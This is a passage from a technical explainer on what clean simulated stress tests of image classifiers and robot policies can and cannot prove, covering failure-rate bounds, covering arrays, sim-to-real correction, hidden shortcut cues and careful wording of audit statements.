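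The formula gives the wrong answer because the 41 scenes are not a random sample. The sweep could not include a scene with two changes, however many there are. If the tester had drawn 41 scenes at random, this model would almost certainly have failed the first one.

Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) make the same distinction for software. Testers who choose inputs at random can use probability theory to estimate reliability numerically, but if they choose inputs by a fixed rule, a clean result is only as convincing as the rule. A covering array is also a fixed choice of inputs, so its t-way coverage gives no failure rate either.

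Repeating each condition of a sweep can put an upper limit on the failure rate in that condition. If a robot starts from a new random position in each of 20 dim-light episodes and always succeeds, its failure rate in dim light, with everything else at the baseline, is below 13.9% at 95% confidence. More successful episodes would lower this limit, but it still would not apply to dim light with a turned camera.

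### Which interactions would a random sample find?

If every factor has $L$ equally likely levels, the probability that $n$ random scenes all miss a particular combination of $t$ levels is $(1-L^{-t})^n$, as in the counting argument for covering arrays. With five levels per factor, the chances that at least one scene includes the combination are as follows.

| Factors in the combination | Share of all scenes | Scenes needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 3,000 scenes |
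|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/25 | 74 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1/125 | 373 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1/625 | 1,871 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 1/3,125 | 9,361 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 1/15,625 | 46,807 | 17.5% |

A sample of 3,000 scenes has an 82.5% chance of missing a particular six-factor combination. This chance does not depend on the total number of factors in the simulator.

The table gives the chance of including one particular combination. Including every combination takes more scenes. Ten five-level factors have 15,000 three-factor combinations, and 373 random scenes miss about 750 of them. If exactly one combination is harmful, there is a 5% chance that the scenes miss it.

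The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean scenes rules out a four-factor combination that always causes failure, because that would produce a failure rate of at least 0.16%. A harmful six-factor combination adds only 0.0064%, which is within the limit, but sixteen of them that never occur in the same scene would together exceed it. A clean sample can therefore rule out a large collection of rare failures even though it would probably miss any one of them.

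The chance that a random sample includes a failure depends on how much of the factor space the failure fills, and interaction order is only a rough guide to that. The failure of the earlier robot with two critical 1% bands involves only two factors, but it fills less of the space than one harmful combination of five five-level factors. A random sample of 3,000 scenes misses the robot's failure 74% of the time.

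*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) compared random tests with covering arrays for software whose features can be combined freely. As the number of features grew, random testing became more effective and approached the effectiveness of the arrays. When the test budget was too small for a full array, random testing still had a minimum chance of detecting a fault of any interaction order.

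They also proved that random testing can do arbitrarily worse when some combinations are forbidden. For example, suppose a simulator allows a special camera only when nine other five-level factors are each at one particular level. Then only one valid scene in about two million contains that camera. An array that covers every level must include this scene, but a random sample almost never would.

### Can smoothness cover the gaps between tests?

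A known limit on how quickly the model's score can change, like the one in the previous section, lets a tester prove that scenes nobody ran would pass. Let $f(x)$ be the score for scene $x$, with failure at zero or below. The score has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for every pair of scenes. In the earlier example, $K = 3$.

To cover a whole factor space with $k$ factors scaled from 0 to 1, divide each factor's range into $g$ equal parts and test the centre of every resulting cell. The farthest points of a cell are its corners, at a distance of $\sqrt{k}/(2g)$. If every centre scores at least $m$, no scene can fail as long as

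$$\frac{K\sqrt{k}}{2g} < m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g > \frac{K\sqrt{k}}{2m}.$$

The grid contains $g^k$ scenes. With $K = 3$ and $m = 0.3$, the cost rises quickly:

| Factors | Parts per factor | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 trillion |

Other arrangements of points can be more efficient than a grid, but by the earlier volume calculation, any arrangement needs at least 3.9 billion scenes for ten factors. A random sample of 3,000 scenes gives the same 0.1% limit whether there are ten factors or a hundred. The grid gives a stronger guarantee because it rules out every failure in the factor space, not just a failure rate above that limit.

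Far fewer scenes are needed if most factors barely matter. Suppose eight of the ten factors can each move the score by at most 0.01 across their range, and the other two have a limit of 3 each. Holding the eight at the middle of their ranges leaves an error of at most 8 × 0.005 = 0.04. A 12 × 12 grid over the other two leaves an error of at most 2 × 3 × 1/24 = 0.25. The total is 0.29, so 144 scenes with scores of at least 0.3 would be enough.

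But the tester has to know that each of the eight factors has little effect at every setting of the others, which an OFAT sweep cannot show. In the earlier classifier with $p = 0.9 - 0.5ab$, both slopes are zero at the baseline, so a tester who used them as the limit would wrongly conclude that the classifier never fails.

The steepest slope measured in the tests is only a lower bound on $K$, because the tests can miss a sudden drop between two scenes. For many networks, one can calculate an upper bound on how quickly the output changes with the image by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. Twenty layers that each stretch differences by up to a factor of two give a bound of about a million, which is usually far too loose to help. The tester also needs an upper bound on how quickly the rendered image changes with the scene. There may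 be no such bound when an object's edge moves across a pixel or a robot loses its grip.

Combining proof with sampling can also rule out a lower failure rate than sampling alone. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a small safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens 0.57% of the time. An automated solver proves that smaller inputs are safe, and their tool then samples only from the rest. If 3,000 samples from that part all pass, the overall failure rate is below 0.57% of 0.1%, or about six in a million. The tool works on programs with integer inputs and simple arithmetic, so it couldn't handle an image classifier.

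### When real scenes differ from simulated ones

The limit from a random sample, like an importance-sampling estimate, depends on the assumed distribution of scenes. If no scene is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the limit, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. If the simulator also cannot produce 2% of the scenes that occur in use, such as those with rain on the lens, all of those could fail, which adds about two percentage points to the limit. Simulating more scenes does not reduce that addition.

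Even a faithful copy of a real scene may produce a different outcome. Badithela and colleagues correct for this with SureSim, a method that runs some trials both in simulation and on a physical robot. For $N$ simulated trials with scores $f_i$, and $n$ paired trials with real scores $y_j$ and simulated scores $f_j$, one version of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-f_j\right).$$

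The second term adds the average difference between real and simulated results. If the simulator overstates the robot's success rate by ten points, the correction is about −10 points.

They tested this on a robot trained only to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and up to 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for physical trials alone. Adding simulation reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally narrow interval by over 25%.

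The saving depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. The correlation was 0.72 in the tomato experiment and about −0.05 in a different experiment with the robot model π0, where simulation saved nothing. Even with a good simulator, the interval eventually stops narrowing because the correction depends on a small number of real trials.

The same problem affects a clean result. Suppose a robot passes 3,000 random simulated scenes, and in 60 further random scenes, run both in simulation and physically, it never fails a physical trial after passing the same scene in simulation. The rate of such mismatches could still be as high as 4.9%, by the same formula with $n = 60$. Adding the 0.1% limit from the 3,000 simulated scenes gives a real failure rate of up to 5%, nearly all of it from the 60 physical trials. The confidence is 90% because either limit could be wrong.

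### Counting the same object many times

The formula for $p_{\max}$ assumes that each scene is an independent test. Suppose a tester renders 100 mugs from 30 viewpoints each, and the classifier gets all 3,000 images right. If some mug shapes would make the classifier fail from every viewpoint, the 30 images of each mug are effectively one test for such shapes. The upper limit on the share of mugs with these shapes is then about 3% (from $n = 100$) instead of 0.1% (from $n = 3{,}000$).

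Most cases lie between these extremes, since some failures depend on the mug and others on the viewpoint. A cautious tester can draw a new mug for every scene or count all the scenes with the same mug as one result. For the tomato robot, Badithela and colleagues averaged the five physical trials with each object into a single score.

*CORE-RL* resets the simulator to a new random state before every episode so that nothing carries over between episodes. Such resets would not remove the problem with the mugs. If the tester chose one of the 100 mugs at random for each of 3,000 independent scenes, the 0.1% limit would be valid only for those 100 mugs.

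### Testing again after a fix

Suppose a classifier has a failure rate of 1%, so about 30 of 3,000 random scenes fail. Its developers add those scenes to the training data, and the new version learns to classify them correctly but doesn't improve on other scenes. It passes all 3,000, but it still fails on about 1% of new scenes, ten times the rate the formula gives. The 3,000 scenes are no longer a random sample for this version, because the developers used them to build it.

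Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine models for predicting reliability after a repair. Each repair produces a new program, so predicting its reliability from the results of earlier versions is extrapolation. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions as programmers removed bugs. The logarithms of these probabilities fall roughly on a straight line, but nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. Retraining a neural network is arguably less predictable than repairing a bug, because it can change answers that were previously right.

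Drawing new scenes after every fix helps, but a model can still pass by chance. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 new scenes. If its developers make small changes that don't help and draw a new sample each time, they have about an even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts. One remedy is to set a maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each must use a threshold of 0.5%, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 5,300 scenes without a failure instead of 3,000.

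Stopping a single test when the results look good causes a similar error. Ray and Thakkar explain that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed for a sample size chosen in advance, but not if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. Their tool uses *confidence sequences*, wider intervals that remain valid at every sample size at once. Adaptive tests need similar care, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops a finite-sample guarantee for importance sampling.

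### A low average with a bad slice

A low limit on the overall failure rate can still allow a high failure rate in a small part of the factor space. If night scenes make up 1% of the test distribution, an overall rate of 0.1% is compatible with a 10% failure rate at night. If they make up only 0.1% of it, the model could fail in every night scene.

A tester who cares about night scenes has to sample them separately, and needs 3,000 without a failure to put an upper limit of 0.1% on their failure rate. Ten such groups take 30,000 scenes, or about 53,000 if all ten limits must hold together with 95% confidence. Testers can combine properties to define groups, but the number of groups then grows in the same way as the factor space.

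Robotaxi crash rates show how much an average can vary between groups. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the overall crash rate was 68% lower over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

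The reported reduction also depends on the outcome and comparison chosen. Among these three cities, Waymo reports the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) and the smallest in Los Angeles (62%). Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were 48% below it.

### The cost of showing very low rates

Since the limit is about $3/n$, a target ten times lower takes ten times as many clean scenes.

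| Failure rate to rule out | Clean scenes needed | Time at fifteen seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,400 years |

Ray and Thakkar give the last of these rates as an example of an extremely strict target. A thousand machines could run those scenes in about 17 months, but the result would apply only to the simulator. Showing by random trials that success in simulation coincides with real failure less than once in a billion times would take another three billion trials, all in the real world.

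In 1993, Butler and Finelli made the same argument about flight control software, with a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. One copy of a system that just meets this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Removing bugs and extrapolating the trend does not avoid the wait. In the experiment with six versions, the fitted trend line reaches the target after 23 repairs, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

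Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends random testing for its most critical software, but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

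Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to establish its death rate. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that humans drove. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving.

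Waymo's fleet has now driven almost the first of these distances, with 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles by the exact formula. If the software changed during that period, several different systems also drove those miles.

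Measuring more common outcomes takes far less driving. Waymo reported that, through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same 220.6 million miles, a reduction of 47 crashes. This implies about three such crashes, compared with the 50 expected of human drivers. The upper limit for three events is about 7.8, still far below 50. Quartz (2026) notes that counts of the worst crashes remain small, which limits what anyone can conclude about deaths alone.

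Engineers sometimes try to avoid long tests by multiplying failure rates. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli warn that independence is hard to check. If the programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see it happen. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if failures were independent. A stress tester also assumes independence when multiplying the failure rates for dim light and a turned camera to estimate how often the two together cause a failure.

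## Does a clean sweep show that a model does not rely on a hidden cue?

A test with no failures does not show that the model ignores a particular cue, such as the background, even if the scenes were sampled at random. The test log is enough to show that the model did not fail in the tested scenes. If those scenes were randomly sampled from a stated distribution, the results can also support a claim that the model seldom fails in scenes from that distribution.

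A model can have a low failure rate and still depend completely on a cue. Most of the robots that Gerigk and colleagues trained depended on the background in this way. A model can also use a cue harmlessly. If grass makes a classifier slightly more confident that an image shows a cow but never changes its answer, a pass-or-fail test will never reveal that the classifier uses the grass.

A model *uses* a cue if its output differs for at least one pair of scenes that are identical except for that cue. Finding one such pair proves that the model uses the cue. To prove that it doesn't, the tester would have to know that the outputs match for every pair of scenes that differ only in that cue.

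### Another model could pass the same tests

Suppose a simulator has ten factors, including the background, and each has five levels, giving 9,765,625 possible scenes. One classifier ignores the background in every scene and passes a test of 3,000 of them. A second classifier gives the same answers in those 3,000 scenes but follows the background in the other 9,762,625. Both would produce the same test log, so the tester cannot tell from the log which classifier was tested. The same argument applies to any finite set of test scenes that leaves other scenes untested.

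Random sampling weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The background-following classifier would almost certainly have failed at least one scene if it had been built before the tester drew them. But a classifier that fails because of the background in only about 9,700 scenes, or 0.1% of the factor space, has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 sampled scenes.

The concern raised by the imaginary classifier also applies to real models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary training produces models that agree on the usual tests and differ elsewhere. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

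One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people $I$ grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period fits them as well as a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period, because both give growth of 0.2 per day. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1+\ln R)/R$, where $R = \beta D$. That is 30% for the ten-day period and 5% for the two-day period.

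D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real applications. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. All were close to 75.9% accurate on the standard validation images, but their performance under stress tests depended on the seed. In another experiment, 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their ranking on other patients.

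An audit of one trained network therefore doesn't carry over to a retrained copy, even if the data and code are the same.

### What would justify the conclusion?

To conclude that a model doesn't use a cue, the tester has to assume something that rules out models like the imaginary classifier.

One possible assumption is a maximum interaction order. If any harmful use of the cue would show up when at most three factors take particular levels, a clean covering array of strength 3 rules it out at the levels tested. A tester can look for evidence for this assumption by running every combination of a few factors and checking whether results from the smaller combinations predict those from the larger ones.

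Alavi did this with networks that distinguish cats from dogs, after planting four shortcuts in the training images: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. He measured how reversing each shortcut alone changed an image's score, and the sum of these effects explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across groups, including those with several shortcuts reversed. The shortcuts' effects on the score were therefore close to additive, but the study tested only four planted cues in one type of network. In *M3-Test*, by contrast, some failures of the vision-language models occurred only when four factors were at particular levels.

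Another possible assumption is smoothness, but it would need a proven limit on how quickly the output can change, like the Lipschitz constant described earlier. Even with such a limit, smoothness doesn't help when a cue has no intermediate levels, such as the type of ground, because results on grass and gravel put no limit on what happens on snow.

The tester could instead assume that if the model uses the cue at all, it does so in some minimum share of scenes. The tester would then draw random scenes, change only the cue in each, and compare the model's outputs before and after. If changing the cue changes the output in at least 0.1% of scenes, a test of 3,000 scenes has at least a 95% chance of including one where the output changes.

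The training data can make it plausible that a cue affects at least some minimum share of scenes. A rule that a model learned from thousands of ordinary photographs probably affects many scenes, while a cue planted on purpose might appear only as one rare pattern. A more common problem is masking, where one cue hides the model's reliance on another. If 99.99% of the random scenes contain a fence, removing the grass will almost never change the answer of a classifier that needs only one of the two. The random scenes should therefore often leave out other suspected cues.

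### Did the robot understand the instruction or ignore it?

When a change has little effect, the model may have learned to handle it, may be ignoring that input, or may be getting the same information from another source. In the tests behind LIBERO-Plus, for example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5% when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. They describe the model as barely affected, which understates a 15.6-point drop, though moving the camera lowered the rate by 37.4 points. In the finished benchmark, the model succeeded in 99.0% of trials with reworded instructions on the Object suite, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

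Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model understands rewordings, it picks out keywords, or it makes little use of the words. To distinguish these, they left the instruction blank. Performance on the Object suite stayed about the same, so the model did not need the words there. But each scene also indicates which task the robot learned in it, so the model might have relied on the scene when the instruction was blank and still followed the words when they were present.

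They then changed the goal while keeping the scene, for example by asking for butter where the robot had learned to pick up alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. The recordings show the robot still picking up the soup, so in these tasks the model was ignoring the instruction rather than trying to reach the butter and failing.

It does not ignore language everywhere. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without instructions.

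| Suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% |

Fei and colleagues had reported a significant decline only on the Long suite. The pattern Fang and colleagues found is easier to explain, because all tasks in the Goal suite share one scene and only the words identify the task. It also fits the rewording results in LIBERO-Plus, where the model did worst on the Goal suite, at 53.2%.

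Fang and colleagues also found signs that a familiar object can mask the influence of language. When given new instructions in familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 6.8% of trials on one set of tasks. This rose to 31.9% after they removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene. Some of the increase could be accidental contact, since fewer objects were left to touch. But average success for the three models they tested also doubled, from 20% to 40%, which accidental contact is less likely to explain.

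### A second camera can hide a weakness

Several models in the LIBERO-Plus experiments lost only about ten points when the lighting changed. To test whether this meant they could recognise objects in any light, Fei and colleagues replaced the camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when all cameras were black. When only the main camera was black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, because a camera on the robot's wrist still had a close view of the objects.

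The wrist view probably changes less with the room's lighting, which would explain part of the models' robustness. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11.3 points under lighting changes, while a version trained without the wrist camera lost 27.1. The experiment did not include blacking out only the wrist camera, which would have completed the two-by-two comparison. Anyone relying on the lighting result should therefore check that the robot's wrist camera will be present and working during use.

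### Two planted cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, planted two cues in a dataset called UrbanCars and varied them together. Each image has a car in the centre, and the cues are the background and another object on the right. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, urban cars usually appear in places such as alleys and beside objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on forest roads and beside animals such as cows.

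Each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of training images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. The test set contains equal numbers of every combination. The published results for standard training imply these accuracies:

| | Object matches the car | Object does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the car | 99.2% | 86.4% |
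| Background does not match | 82.3% | 28.4% |

A one-factor-at-a-time sweep that starts with both cues matching would show accuracy losses of about 17 and 13 percentage points. If these losses added, accuracy with both cues mismatched would be about 70%, but it was 28.4%. Adding the losses on the log-odds scale instead predicts about 20%, which is closer, so the network may have been adding up evidence from the two cues. Either way, the sweep would make the classifier look far less dependent on the cues than it is.

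Li and colleagues then tried methods to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The table shows the change in each classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, relative to its average accuracy when the cues are as common as in training.

| Training method | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix, which mixes patches of different images | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
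| Resampling to balance backgrounds | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampling to balance objects | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

After resampling balanced the backgrounds, a test that varied only the background would have given a clean result, even though the loss from a mismatched object had more than tripled. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced all three losses. It trains a separate final layer for each type of altered image, so it requires knowing which types of cue to alter.

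A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives the other cue more weight. Alavi's linear analysis offers another explanation. Suppose the core feature, the car itself, has a weight of 1 and each cue has a weight of 2. When only the object points to the wrong answer, the margin is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the classifier is right. If retraining removes the weight on the background, the background no longer offsets the object. The margin becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier is wrong, even though the weight on the object is still 2.

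Alavi found this pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Retraining the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and reached 98.2% when the network learned to ignore both shortcuts.

Reducing a network's reliance on one cue can also reduce its reliance on others. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that image compression, resizing and different cameras leave in the pixels. When they made networks less sensitive to compression, the networks also became less sensitive to other traces. The researchers suggest that networks use a broad class of low-level signals, in which case one correction could affect many of them at once. A car's background and a nearby cow have less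 in common, so correcting for one may not affect reliance on the other. A tester should recheck every suspected cue after a correction, since its effect on the others is hard to predict.

### Better ways to look for a cue

Testers can remove all the suspected cues together, or put a cue in conflict with the right answer. These probes detect different rules, as the following imaginary cow classifiers show.

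| What the classifier uses | Blank background | Background typical of horses | Background typical of horses, cow half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background if there is one, otherwise shape | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shape, or background if the animal is half hidden | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Shape only | Right | Right | Right |

Removing the background doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on it if the classifier can use the animal's shape instead. Pairing the animal with a conflicting background does reveal this, unless the classifier uses the background only when part of the animal is hidden. To detect that, the tester has to repeat the conflict test on images where the animal is partly hidden. A classifier that uses the background only in night scenes would pass all three tests if they used only daylight scenes.

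*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) traces the use of such conflicts to a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues that set an object's shape against its texture.

In a good conflict test, each explanation predicts a different result. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six robot models first closed their grippers. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one, five models almost always went to the place where the requested object had been in training. This didn't show whether the models were following the scene or the words, since either would have led them to the same place.

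The researchers then kept a familiar scene but requested a different object. The location used in the scene's original task, the requested object's location in training and its current location were all different. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the original task's location. Three related models, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and $\pi_{0.5}$, mostly went to the requested object's location in training, so they had used the instruction, but only to select a location learned in training.

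Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the effect of blocking part of a model can depend on the starting scene. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can influence movement directly or by changing how the model processes the image. Blocking the direct route seemed to make almost no difference in familiar scenes, where the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. When the object had moved, blocking the same route increased correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. The direct route had been pulling the arm towards the object's old location, which did no harm while the object was still there.

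The tester should also record the model's scores, because a cue may influence them even when the model's answer follows a conflicting cue. Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts, then randomised one shortcut at a time to look for them. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcut in three of five training runs, while measuring changes in the score revealed all eight.

With five suspected cues, a tester can run all 32 combinations of present and absent cues on each of 100 random baselines. That takes 3,200 scenes, or about 13 hours at fifteen seconds per scene. These runs should reveal any dependence on the cues that is common across baselines, including dependence on all five at once.

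### Cues that the simulator lacks

No test plan can vary a cue that the simulator doesn't contain. If a feature has the same value in every rendered scene, even a full factorial test can't measure the effect of changing it.

Li and colleagues found such a cue in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network became more likely to answer "carton". A tester could render cartons in every pose, light and background without discovering the watermark's effect, unless the simulator also had a control for adding watermarks.

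The traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are harder to suspect because people can barely see them. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers also compressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own compression setting. The more closely the setting was tied to the class, the more compression affected the networks' predictions. A simulator that saves every image the same way would never reveal this dependence.

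Real images can suggest which controls to add. Li and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced the network's answer, and the maps highlighted the watermark. Alavi's procedure compares the captions of images that a network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with the captions of those it classifies most confidently, and derives suspected cues from the differences. It identified both the background and the watermark in the bird photographs, though in one run it found the watermark only after the network had learned to ignore the background. Neither method can identify a cue that is missing from the available images.

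### Writing an audit statement

Suppose an audit of an image classifier concludes: "Simulated stress testing found no failures, so the model is robust and does not rely on the background." Even if every test was clean, this claims too much. A more careful statement, with invented details, might read:

> The audit team tested version 2.3 of the mug classifier in version 5.1 of the simulator. It varied ten factors at five levels each, which the appendix lists: mug shape, pose, distance, camera height, camera angle, light intensity, light direction, light colour, background and blur. The classifier passed 1,198 scenes that together contain every combination of levels of any three factors. It also passed 3,000 scenes drawn independently with all combinations of levels equally likely, so its failure rate under that distribution is below 0.1%. In another 3,000 scenes from the same distribution,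 the team replaced only the background with a random choice from the other four. The answer never changed, so such a replacement changes it in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Each limit separately has 95% confidence. The classifier may still use the background in rare scenes, and failures that need four or more particular settings may remain. The team did not test other backgrounds, values between the listed levels, watermarks, image compression or real cameras. These results do not apply to retrained versions, and the two limits do not apply to other distributions of scenes.
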